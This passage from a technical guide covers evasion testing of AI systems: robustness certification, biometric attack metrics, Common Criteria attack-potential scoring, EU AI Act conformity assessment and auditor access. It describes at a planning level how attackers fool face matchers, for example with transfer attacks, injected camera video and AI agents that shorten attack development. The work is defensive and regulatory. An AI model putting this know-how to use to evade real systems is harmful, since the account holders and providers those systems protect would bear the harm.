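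More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes images harder to recognise, so accuracy falls. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly, so the system estimates a lower bound from a sample of copies, using the same statistics as before. Adding copies increases the radius only slowly. If all 1,000 copies get the same label, the radius is at most about 2.5σ at 99.9% confidence, and with 100,000 copies it is at most 3.8σ.

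**Formal verification** analyses the model mathematically, without changing the system. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is an international standard on using such methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A simple method calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take. If every feature of the toy filter's message can move by up to 0.08, the score must lie between 0.02 and 0.18. The score is always positive, so no attack within that budget works. At a budget of 0.11, the range is −0.01 to 0.21, which includes negative scores, so the proof fails.

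In a deep network, these ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose two neurons always output the same number, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks only the ranges gives a range of −1 to 1. The verifier may then be unable to prove that a robust network is robust. More exact methods track how the neurons' outputs are related, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. A verifier can therefore return "proved", "counterexample found" or "unknown", and a test plan has to specify how to count the unknowns.

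Proofs and attacks work well together because proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy and attacks give an upper bound. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, the system got 920 right and an attack broke 138 of those, leaving 782. Suppose a verifier proves that 610 inputs are safe within the same budget. Robust accuracy must then be between 61% and 78.2%, and the other 172 inputs that survived the attack are undecided. If the criterion is 60%, the system passes, and no new attack within that budget can change the result. If it is 80%, the system fails. If it is 70%, the test is inconclusive, and the provider needs either a better attack or a better proof.

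A proof covers only the changes that someone has described mathematically. A proof for small L2 changes doesn't cover a wig or a forged document, and a proof about the matcher doesn't cover the software that crops the face. A proof also shows only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can be provably stable. Each proof usually concerns one input. Proving that 610 test images are safe supports an estimate for similar images, but it doesn't guarantee that the next customer's video is safe.

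### How biometric tests decide

In biometrics, testers have been turning attack results into certificates for years. A presentation attack means showing something to the sensor to mislead the system, such as a printed photo, a mask or a video on a screen. Testers group the fakes into types, each made by the same method, and calculate an error rate for each type. The standard's name for it is the attack presentation classification error rate, or APCER. *Deep Learning based Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2023) gives the formula:

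APCER = 1 − (1/N) · Σ RESᵢ

N is the number of attempts with one type of fake. RESᵢ is 1 if the system classifies the i-th attempt as an attack and 0 if it classifies it as a real person. If the system recognises 141 of 150 masks, the APCER for that type of mask is 1 − 141/150, or 6%.

APCER measures only the part of the system that detects fakes. A mask might get past this part but not look enough like the victim to unlock the account. To measure the whole system, testers use the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of attempts with one type of fake that the system accepts. FIDO bases its certification on IAPAR, which is also closer than APCER to what an evasion test of a complete system should measure.

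A FIDO lab tests 14 types of fake on 15 people. It makes one fake of each type for each person, 210 in all, and tries each one ten times. That gives 150 attempts per type and 2,100 in total. The current limits are:

| | Login components, levels 1 and 1+ | Login components, levels 2 and 2+ | Remote face checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest rate for any one type | 15% | 7% | 7% |
| Successes allowed out of 150 | 22 | 10 | 10 |
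| Highest rate for all types together | No limit | No limit | 4% |
| Successes allowed out of 2,100 | No limit | No limit | 84 |

These limits come from version 4.1, which the FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* lists as active. The wording is slightly inconsistent, because one clause requires less than 4% while a note allows 84 successes, which is exactly 4%. Anyone writing an acceptance criterion should specify whether a result exactly on the limit passes.

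The limit for each type matters more than the overall limit. If FIDO used only the overall limit, all 84 allowed successes could come from a single type of fake, which would then work 56% of the time.

These limits apply to the observed rate, whereas the limits for accidental matches apply to an upper bound. A system that accepts 10 of 150 fakes passes with a rate of 7%, although the 95% upper bound would be about 11% even if the attempts were independent. They aren't independent, because each set of ten attempts uses the same mask of the same person. In the worst case, all ten attempts always give the same result, and the lab has only 15 independent trials. The upper bound would then be 18% even if the system accepted no fakes.

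The large number of types partly makes up for this. If the true rate were 6% for every type and all attempts were independent, a system would pass any one type about 71% of the time but pass all 14 less than 1% of the time. For this reason, the FIDO Alliance expects vendors to aim well below the limits.

An attacker can also have more than a 7% chance of fooling a system that meets a 7% limit, because they may be able to retry. Remote face checks may allow up to five transactions, a cap that labs normally switch off during the test. If a fake works 7% of the time and the attempts are independent, there is about a 30% chance that at least one of five attempts will succeed.

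### How Common Criteria rates an attack

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, asks how hard an attack is instead of how often it works. The evaluator gives the attack points for five factors and adds them up. The total is called the attack potential, and a higher number means a more difficult attack. Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, in *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, describe how the result affects a certificate:

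| Points | Attack potential needed | Evaluation levels at which the product fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–9 | Basic | All five (AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5) |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | None |

If exploiting a weakness requires a higher attack potential than the chosen level, the evaluator calls it a residual vulnerability, and the product can still be certified. Evaluators don't have to test whether such weaknesses can be exploited, according to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022).

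The scores below are for an example gray-box attack on the face system's video upload. The attacker downloads the public model that the company fine-tuned, spends three weeks developing a transfer attack, and then refines it with 600 uploads, which takes three days with ten accounts. The first column assumes a specialist working without AI. The second assumes someone with ordinary technical skills whose AI agent develops the attack in three days instead of three weeks.

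| Factor | Possible points | Specialist | Less skilled attacker with an AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | 0–19 | 4 (up to a month) | 1 (up to a week) |
| Expertise | 0–8 | 6 (expert) | 3 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0–11 | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Window of opportunity | 0–10 | 4 (moderate) | 4 (moderate) |
| Equipment | 0–9 | 0 (standard) | 0 (standard) |
| Total | 0–57 | 14 | 8 |

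Malacario and colleagues give a range of 0 to 11 for expertise, but the maximum total of 57 adds up only if the range is 0 to 8. O'Donoghue (2026) gives the range as 0 to 8 in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, a presentation for an industry group that develops standards for secure devices.

The attacker gets no points for knowledge, even though this is a gray-box attack, because the points measure how hard the information is to get, and anyone can download the original model. If the attack depended on a confidential list of features instead, it could get 7 points for knowledge. The specialist's total would then rise from 14 to 21, which gives the provider credit for keeping the list secret.

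With 14 points, the attack would prevent certification only at the two highest levels. With 8, it would prevent certification at every level. The product and the weakness are the same in both cases, but the attacker's tools differ.

AI agents complicate the scheme because they can reduce both the time and the expertise an attack needs, which together account for 27 of the 57 points. It isn't clear where an agent belongs in the table. If evaluators treat it as equipment, an ordinary subscription would count as standard and earn no points. O'Donoghue lists agentic AI as a new topic under the time needed to find a weakness, which suggests that evaluators are still working out how to handle it. Until they do, it seems safest to rate each attack by the easiest route available on the day of the test, including routes that use an agent.

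The window of opportunity an attack needs is harder for an agent to reduce. An agent can write the attack in an afternoon, but it still has to get its uploads past the account limits. Access limits may therefore lose less of their protective value than attack complexity does, although they don't stop a transfer attack that works the first time.

### What carries over to evasion tests

Three practices from the two schemes would improve an evasion test: reporting each type of attack separately, fixing the system's decision threshold for the whole test, and keeping detailed records. FIDO requires the same threshold for fakes, accidental matches and honest users, so a vendor can't use a strict setting to pass the attack test and a lenient one to show that customers rarely get rejected. FIDO labs also log every interaction with the system, including failed attempts and cleaning the sensor. Under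 the Common Criteria evaluation methodology (2022), evaluators check that the developer's test records contain the plans, expected results and actual results, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests.

FIDO's 7% limit doesn't carry over to evasion tests. In a FIDO test, one trial is one transaction with a fake made from a fixed recipe. In an evasion test, one trial should be a complete attack on one input, in which the attacker may send thousands of queries and adapts to the system's answers. Successes also differ in how reliably they repeat. A mask that worked once may fail the next time, but a video file that fooled a deterministic system will normally fool it again whenever the attacker submits it.

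Evasion testers also shouldn't copy FIDO's practice of giving vendors the recipes well in advance, since a developer could train the model on them.

The biometric schemes also leave out some of the entry points that matter most for evasion. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the sensor. For video injected behind the camera, a FIDO lab checks whether the vendor has documented its protections, but doesn't have to attack them. A face system could therefore be FIDO-certified even if no one had tested its video upload with adversarial examples.

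Common Criteria is a poor fit for evasion attacks in other ways. It treats a weakness as either exploitable or not, but an evasion attack may work on 18% of inputs. It also assumes the worst possible impact for every weakness, so a misread holiday photo would count as much as a hijacked bank account. O'Donoghue adds that the version for smartcards, which evaluators often use for other products, hardly covers attacks with several parts, such as the one that combines the partner interface with the camera feed.

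Evasion testers could use one feature of the smartcard version. It rates the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, while the general version combines them. For evasion the difference can be very large, because someone who spends months on an attack can publish the code, and the next attacker only has to run it.

The two approaches can also be combined, and biometric standards already do this. ISO/IEC's *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020), which applies Common Criteria to the detection of fakes, has one set of activities for measuring error rates and another for trying out variations of the fakes and rating the weaknesses found. ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines an error rate for the most successful type of fake within a given attack potential. The face company could do the same for evasion by setting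 a separate limit for each level of effort. The numbers here are again invented, and the results are 95% upper bounds for 300 pairs:

| Effort the attack needs | Limit | Result with the specialist's rating | Result with the AI agent's rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 2% | 1% (0 pairs): pass | 22% (54 pairs): fail |
| Up to enhanced-basic | 5% | 3.9% (6 pairs): pass | 22% (54 pairs): fail |
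| Up to moderate | 25% | 22% (54 pairs): pass | 22% (54 pairs): pass |

Each row includes the attacks from the rows above it, since a more capable attacker can use the easy attacks too. The 54 pairs are the 18% on which the attack succeeded within 600 uploads at an ε of 8/255. When the agent lowers that attack's score from 14 points to 8, all 54 pairs move into the basic row and the system fails, although its success curves haven't changed.

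A pass of this kind therefore needs a date and a list of the assumptions behind each rating. Evasion testers could adapt a rule from the Swedish certification body. If at least 30 days have passed between the evaluator's search for publicly known vulnerabilities and the final version of the report's review, the evaluator should search again. For evasion, that search should cover new attack methods and new tools that make old attacks easier. If a new tool changes a rating, the company can recalculate the table from its existing records, but if the attack method is new, the company has to run the attack.

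## What EU conformity assessment requires and what the assessor may see

High-risk AI systems must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market in the EU. The assessment shows whether a system meets its legal requirements, which include resistance to evasion. Some providers carry out the assessment themselves, while others need a notified body, an independent organisation designated under EU law to assess products.

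*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026, changed the AI Act's dates and some of its procedures. It did not change the Act's articles on testing and cybersecurity or its annexes on technical documentation and assessment.

### What the Act requires on evasion

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

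The wording sets no limit on the size of the change, so it covers a wig or a cropped logo as well as a pixel pattern. The duty applies to the whole system, not only the model. The ID.me fraud, for example, relied on a forged document rather than a weakness in the face matcher.

"Unauthorised third parties" is harder to interpret. The more sensible reading is that it covers anyone who isn't authorised to alter the system's outputs, even if they have a valid account. A bank customer is authorised to upload a video and a partner company is authorised to query the matcher, so leaving out everyone with a valid account would exclude most of the attackers in the face-identification example. A tester should plan for the broader reading.

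*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that in machine learning, a lack of robustness can have adversarial or non-adversarial causes. Article 15 of the Act instead covers errors and faults under robustness, and deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. A provider who files an evasion test only under "robustness" may leave the cybersecurity part of the file empty.

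Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. Providers are therefore legally required to set the acceptance criterion before the test. A limit such as "with 95% confidence, the attack succeeds on no more than 2% of inputs" fits the wording well. A Common Criteria rating on its own probably doesn't, because it contains no probability. The provider must also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

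A new paragraph in Article 42 treats a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. According to a recital in the amending regulation, this applies only to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers those requirements. If the declaration covers passwords and software updates but not evasion, the system would not be treated as meeting Article 15's requirements on evasion.

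### Who carries out the assessment, and from when

Article 43 divides high-risk systems mainly by their use. The table combines it with the 2026 amendments:

| Type of system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biometric systems in Annex III, if the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
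| Biometric systems in Annex III, in other cases | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products listed in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in products listed in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and machinery | Set by the product's own law | Set by the product's own law |

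A harmonised standard is a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows it is legally presumed to comply. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, a biometric provider needs the notified body only for the restricted part. Where suitable standards are missing, the Commission can adopt technical rules called common specifications.

Under self-assessment, no outsider has to see the evasion test before the product goes on sale. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to check its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process. For many high-risk systems, the first independent reader of the test report may therefore be a market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale and may not see the report until after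 something has gone wrong.

Many of the systems discussed so far would fall outside these rules. Spam filters and malware detectors aren't high-risk in most uses. Cars are in Section B, so Article 15 doesn't apply directly to their sign recognition, although the EU plans to add matching requirements to the laws for those products. The amended Act lets member states allow road tests and similar trials to check such systems against its requirements.

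Even the hypothetical face system may not be high-risk. The Act defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, but these customers film themselves. The same matcher would probably count as high-risk if a stadium used it to pick out banned visitors in a crowd. A provider should determine whether its system is high-risk before planning the assessment, but the company has good reason to test for evasion either way.

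For products in Section A, the amendments give the notified body slightly more power. It now also assesses the AI quality management system and can run additional tests during its periodic audits. A manufacturer whose product law allows self-assessment can still self-assess, but only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where product law already protects people equally well, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements there.

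The Commission's AI Office may be responsible for any third-party assessment of a high-risk system if the provider builds the system on its own general-purpose model or the system is part of a very large online platform. The office must have a notified body do the testing, and the provider pays.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. New units of an old model can also stay exempt. The exemption could discourage providers from fixing a system they find easy to evade, because retraining the model might count as a significant change and subject the system to the full requirements.

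### The draft standard for cybersecurity

The Act's requirements are general, so providers will look to standards for the details. CEN-CENELEC wrote the draft prEN 18282 to support Article 15(5). Its clauses form a chain in which each step depends on the one before. The clause subjects below are real, and the examples for the face system's partner interface are invented:

| Clause | Subject | Example |
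| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Circumstances | Partners can send 1,000 videos a day and see exact scores. The original model is public. |
| 7 | Vulnerabilities | Small changes to a face can raise the score, and the scores show which changes help. |
| 8 | Threats | A partner's employee develops an adversarial video and injects it into a phone's camera feed. |
| 9 | Risks | How likely an account takeover is, how much harm it would do, and whether the company accepts that |
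| 10 | Measures | Hide the scores, watch for similar queries, and harden the matcher |
| 11 | Verification and testing | Attack the matcher through the partner interface and the camera feed together |
| 12 | Documentation | Record all of the above |

The order is useful because it stops a provider from working backwards from a favourite attack. If the list of circumstances leaves out the partner interface, the later clauses can't be applied to it.

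Clause 10 sorts the measures against evasion into the five types named in the Act. For the partner interface, hiding the scores would help prevent an attack, and query monitoring would help detect one. Suspending the partner's key would be a response. Retraining the matcher would resolve the weakness, and limiting payments from newly unlocked accounts would control the damage.

Clause 11 matters most to testers. Its headings are life-cycle triggers (events that call for testing), types of test, adversarial testing and acceptance criteria. The part on adversarial testing covers how to identify relevant attacks, how to design and run the tests, and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge.

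The free sample stops in clause 3, so it doesn't include the wording of clause 11. The German standards body sells the draft from €149.80. According to the contents page, all of clause 11 fits on about three and a half pages, and the acceptance criteria share a page with parts of three other topics. That leaves hardly any room for separate thresholds for face matchers, credit scores and medical scanners, so a provider will probably still have to choose and justify its own.

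The introduction also allows a provider to use another measure where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, with a justification in the technical documentation. The draft doesn't cover conventional cybersecurity, so the provider has to make sure somebody addresses stolen partner keys and hijacked cameras, which are often part of an evasion attack.

### Where the standard stands

The draft entered its public enquiry in May 2026, and the German part ran until 15 July. As of June, CEN-CENELEC planned to publish the final standard on 12 January 2027. That would give biometric providers almost eleven months to apply it before the requirements for them take effect.

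The first edition may leave much of the criticism unaddressed. To speed up their AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary measure that allows publication without the usual formal vote if the enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version, which the committee starts preparing as soon as the first is published. If prEN 18282 takes this route, its conflicting definitions of an adversarial example and model evasion could remain in the published text.

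A published standard gives a presumption of compliance only after its reference appears in the Official Journal, and then only for the requirements it covers. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish trade site Ingenieros.es, reports that the reference for EN 18286, the standard on quality management, appeared there in October 2026. EN 18286 helps a company show that it has orderly procedures, but not that its model resists attack. Until the Commission cites a standard for cybersecurity or adopts common specifications, a biometric provider should expect to need a notified body.

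In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudswoman called for more openness about how these standards are drafted. This matters for evasion because a technical committee may settle in a few pages what many companies take "appropriate" to mean.

Three other documents cover similar ground:

- **EN 304 223** is ETSI's published European standard with baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It covers the whole life cycle, from design to disposal, and so is much broader than an evasion test. Being a European standard doesn't make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act.
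- **TS 104 216** is the document ETSI planned as a companion, on how to assess conformance with EN 304 223. Providers should check that a final version is out before they build an assessment on it.
- **ISO/IEC 27090** gives international guidance on security threats to AI systems. It was still a draft when CEN-CENELEC cited it in May 2026. prEN 18282 adapts some of its definitions but doesn't require anyone to follow it.

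All three can help a provider find threats and organise the work, but none can currently replace a cited harmonised standard in the choice between self-assessment and a notified body.

### What the assessor may see

A tester decides how much knowledge to assume the attacker has by asking what a real attacker could find out, while the law or a contract determines what the assessor may see. The assessor's access still limits which attackers they can imitate, since an assessor without the model's parameters can't measure what a white-box attacker could do.

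A test can understate an attacker's success rate if the assessor's uploads are limited. In the invented results for the face system's video upload, an assessor whose test account stopped after 60 uploads would report a success rate of 7% at an ε of 8/255, but an attacker with 6,000 uploads would reach 31%. The provider should lift the limit for the assessor and count the uploads instead.

Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the technical documentation and, where relevant and necessary, has full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate. It can require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own.

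A notified body may access the trained model and its parameters only if it needs them to assess compliance and has already tried "all other reasonable means" and found them insufficient. It must also give reasons for its request, and laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply. The 2026 amendments didn't relax these conditions.

Market surveillance authorities work under slightly different conditions, which Article 74 sets out:

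| | Notified body | Market surveillance authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation | Yes | Yes, where relevant and necessary |
| Data sets | Yes, where relevant and necessary | Yes, where relevant and necessary |
| Parameters | Last resort, with reasons | No separate rule in Article 74 |
| Source code | No separate rule in Annex VII | If necessary, with reasons, after other checks |
| Condition on other checks | Exhausted **and** insufficient | Exhausted **or** insufficient |

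The difference between "and" and "or" could matter, because an authority could ask for the source code as soon as other checks proved insufficient, while a notified body that wants the parameters must also show that it has run out of reasonable alternatives. Source code isn't a substitute for parameters, since a program can define a network's layers without containing the numbers that training produced. The AI Office has a more direct power to order companies to provide access to the systems it supervises and explain them.

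Sometimes the provider doesn't have the parameters either, because it bought the model or uses it through another company's interface. The amended Article 25 requires the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The provider should negotiate access for gradient attacks in that agreement, while it can still choose another supplier. The rule doesn't cover free and open-source components other than general-purpose models, but the parameters of those components are often public.

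### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that it isn't. They write about audits of AI in general, so their argument goes well beyond evasion. It has four main premises:

1. Black-box tests miss failures. Nobody can try every input, and an auditor who sees only the outputs can't study the parts separately or easily find out why something went wrong.
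2. White-box access reveals more. Auditors can use gradients for stronger attacks, examine what happens inside the model, and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities.
3. Information about how a company developed and deployed the system helps auditors aim their tests. This includes code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results. Casper and colleagues call it outside-the-box access.
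4. Technical, physical and legal safeguards can keep the risks of such access low.

They conclude that auditors need more than black-box access for a rigorous audit, and that audit reports should state what access the auditors had.

Black-box access often gives an assessor enough evidence to fail a system on evasion, but seldom enough to pass it. An attack that works proves that the system is vulnerable, even if the assessor couldn't see its internals. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the system is robust, because a better attack may still work, as the gap between AttackVLM and newer attacks on GPT-4o showed.

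White-box access allows stronger tests, but only if the assessor is skilled. An assessor who ran only projected gradient descent on the digit classifier with misleading gradients would have missed most of the errors that Square Attack found without the parameters. But an assessor with the parameters can run both attacks. Fine-tuning matters less here, because an evasion attacker doesn't alter the model.

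The AI Act already grants much of the outside-the-box access, in the form of documentation, test logs and data sets. This access is very useful in an evasion test. For example, an assessor who knows that a company fine-tuned a particular public model can download that model as a substitute.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether companies can safely hand over the model. There are three main objections.

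**Trade secrets.** A model's parameters may be worth more than everything else the company owns, and someone can copy them onto a portable drive. If they leak, a confidentiality agreement lets the company sue but doesn't make the parameters secret again.

**Security** is a stronger objection. Each extra copy of a model could be stolen, and a leak would give later attackers white-box access. This risk matters most for systems whose protection depends on secrecy, but assessors also need access most for those systems, because black-box results are least informative about their worst case.

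Assessors need skilled staff, computing power and time to get unfamiliar code running. Old research code was a major obstacle for the AI agents in the AutoAdvExBench study, so assessors may get little use from model files without help from the provider's engineers. But a provider that has run its own white-box test already has working code, and repeating part of that test should take fairly little work.

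Some notified bodies may lack the skills for adversarial testing. The amended Act lists codes for the kinds of system a notified body can assess. Remote biometric identification has a code, as does AI that processes images and video, but adversarial testing does not. A provider choosing a notified body should ask who would run the attacks and which systems they have successfully attacked before.

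### Supervised access

An assessor can use a model's parameters without taking a copy away, in at least three ways that require different amounts of trust.

The provider can run the attack on the assessor's instructions. Annex VII lets a notified body demand further tests, so the assessor doesn't need access to the parameters. The assessor can easily verify successes by submitting the resulting adversarial examples to the real system, but can't easily verify failures, because the provider might have run the attack badly. The assessor should therefore watch the run and have the provider repeat it on a similar undefended model.

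The assessor can also work on the provider's premises, using a computer that isn't connected to the internet and taking away only the results. This protects the model well, but it is slow, and the assessor needs to be able to bring their own tools.

Casper and colleagues also discuss remote interfaces that let auditors run white-box methods without receiving the parameters. An assessor could send an image and get back the gradient. The interface still needs protection because gradients reveal information about the model. A single gradient would reveal all the toy spam filter's weights. A deep network reveals far less per query, but the provider should still log the queries and close the interface after the assessment.

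It seems sensible for the provider to run the attack first, and for the assessor to go further only if the results raise doubts. This order also fits the last-resort rule, because each step leaves a record of why it wasn't enough. A general wish to be thorough would probably not justify asking for the parameters. Good reasons would include a black-box attack that succeeds on inputs where the provider's white-box attack failed, or a gradient attack that still fails when the perturbation budget is unlimited.

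No notified body will request access to a self-assessed system. The provider can still hire an outside tester and give them full access under contract. If the system could do serious harm, this may be the only independent check before it goes on sale.

### What belongs in the evidence file

Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. It has no separate heading for evasion, so the evidence can easily end up scattered across the file. The table suggests what evidence to collect and where to put it. Much of this evidence goes beyond what the Act explicitly requires.

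| Evidence | What to include | Place in Annex IV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System tested | Versions of the model and software, thresholds, and any difference from the product on sale | 1 and 2(c) |
| Origin of the model | Any public or purchased model, and how the provider changed it | 2(a) |
| Attack surface | Every entry point, who can use it, what they see and how often they can try | 2(c) and 5 |
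| Attackers | Goals, knowledge of each component, query access, and any secret the protection depends on | 5 |
| Acceptance criterion | Limit, confidence level, budgets and reasons, with a date before the first test | 4 and 5 |
| Attacks | Methods, substitutes, libraries, settings and adaptations to the defences | 2(g) |
| Results | Clean accuracy, success curves, the denominator, and the outcome of every attack on every input | 2(g) |
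| Checks on the attacks | Results on an undefended model, and a comparison of black-box and white-box attacks | 2(g) |
| Measures | Defences, monitoring, false alarms, and plans for responding to an attack | 2(h) |
| Remaining risk | Known successful attacks, untested entry points, and who accepted the risk | 3 and 5 |
| Assessor's access | What outside testers could see, what they asked for and what the provider refused | 2(g) |
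| Retests | Triggers, planned changes and monitoring after release | 2(f), 6 and 9 |

The people responsible must date and sign test reports. The provider should also date and sign the test plan, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the threshold came before the results. Depositing a copy with the notified body before the first test would prove that the threshold came first. Publishing a hash of the plan would also let anyone verify the date later, because an edited plan would no longer match the hash.

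The file should include failed tests and earlier versions of the system. If the system failed a first test, then passed a second after the company changed its matcher, an assessor needs both reports to judge whether the developers fixed the weakness or just adapted the system to that test.

Small and medium-sized companies can present the documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The system still has to meet the same requirements.

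A good evidence file also shows attackers how to evade the system, so the provider should keep the attack code and the working adversarial examples in a separate, restricted part and refer to them by number in the main report. The assessor can then check them without every reader of the documentation receiving a copy. The instructions for use should tell customers about the limits that affect them, such as the need for a second check before large payments, but don't have to explain how to get past the matcher.

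### When to test again

Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. If a notified body issued a certificate, the provider also has to report any planned change that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

Providers of systems that keep learning after release can avoid a new assessment for changes they described in advance. For instance, the face company could document that it will update the matcher every month with new images, rerun a fixed set of attacks each time and withdraw any update that exceeds the limit. A fixed set only finds weaknesses that its attacks exploit, so the company should also develop new attacks from time to time.

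These legal triggers depend on changes to the system, but an evasion attack can become easier while the system stays exactly the same. Someone may publish a better attack, leak the list of features or release an AI agent that does a specialist's work. None of this modifies the product, so none of it automatically requires a new conformity assessment. The Act does require risk management throughout the system's life, though, including a review of data collected after release. A provider should therefore retest after either kind of change:

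| Trigger | What to test again |
| --- | --- |
| New parameters or a new original model | All attacks, including the white-box comparison |
| A different threshold | Success rates and rejections of honest users |
| New cropping, compression or filtering | The whole system, with attacks adapted to the new step |
| A new entry point or a new kind of user | That entry point, alone and combined with the others |
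| More detailed outputs or a higher query limit | Query attacks |
| A leak, or publication of the original model | Attacks with the newly available knowledge |
| A new attack method or tool | That attack, and the effort ratings of the old ones |
| A real or suspected evasion | The same method, and variations on it |

Some triggers call for only a partial test. If the company lowers the matching threshold, it can recalculate many of the old results from the recorded scores in minutes. But the old query attacks stopped or changed direction based on the old threshold, so the company needs to rerun a sample of them.

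Retesting is necessary even when there are no known incidents, because successful evasions often look like ordinary use. The company should also set a maximum interval between tests, based on how quickly attacks on similar systems are improving. For a commercial image model in 2026, that interval should be less than a year.
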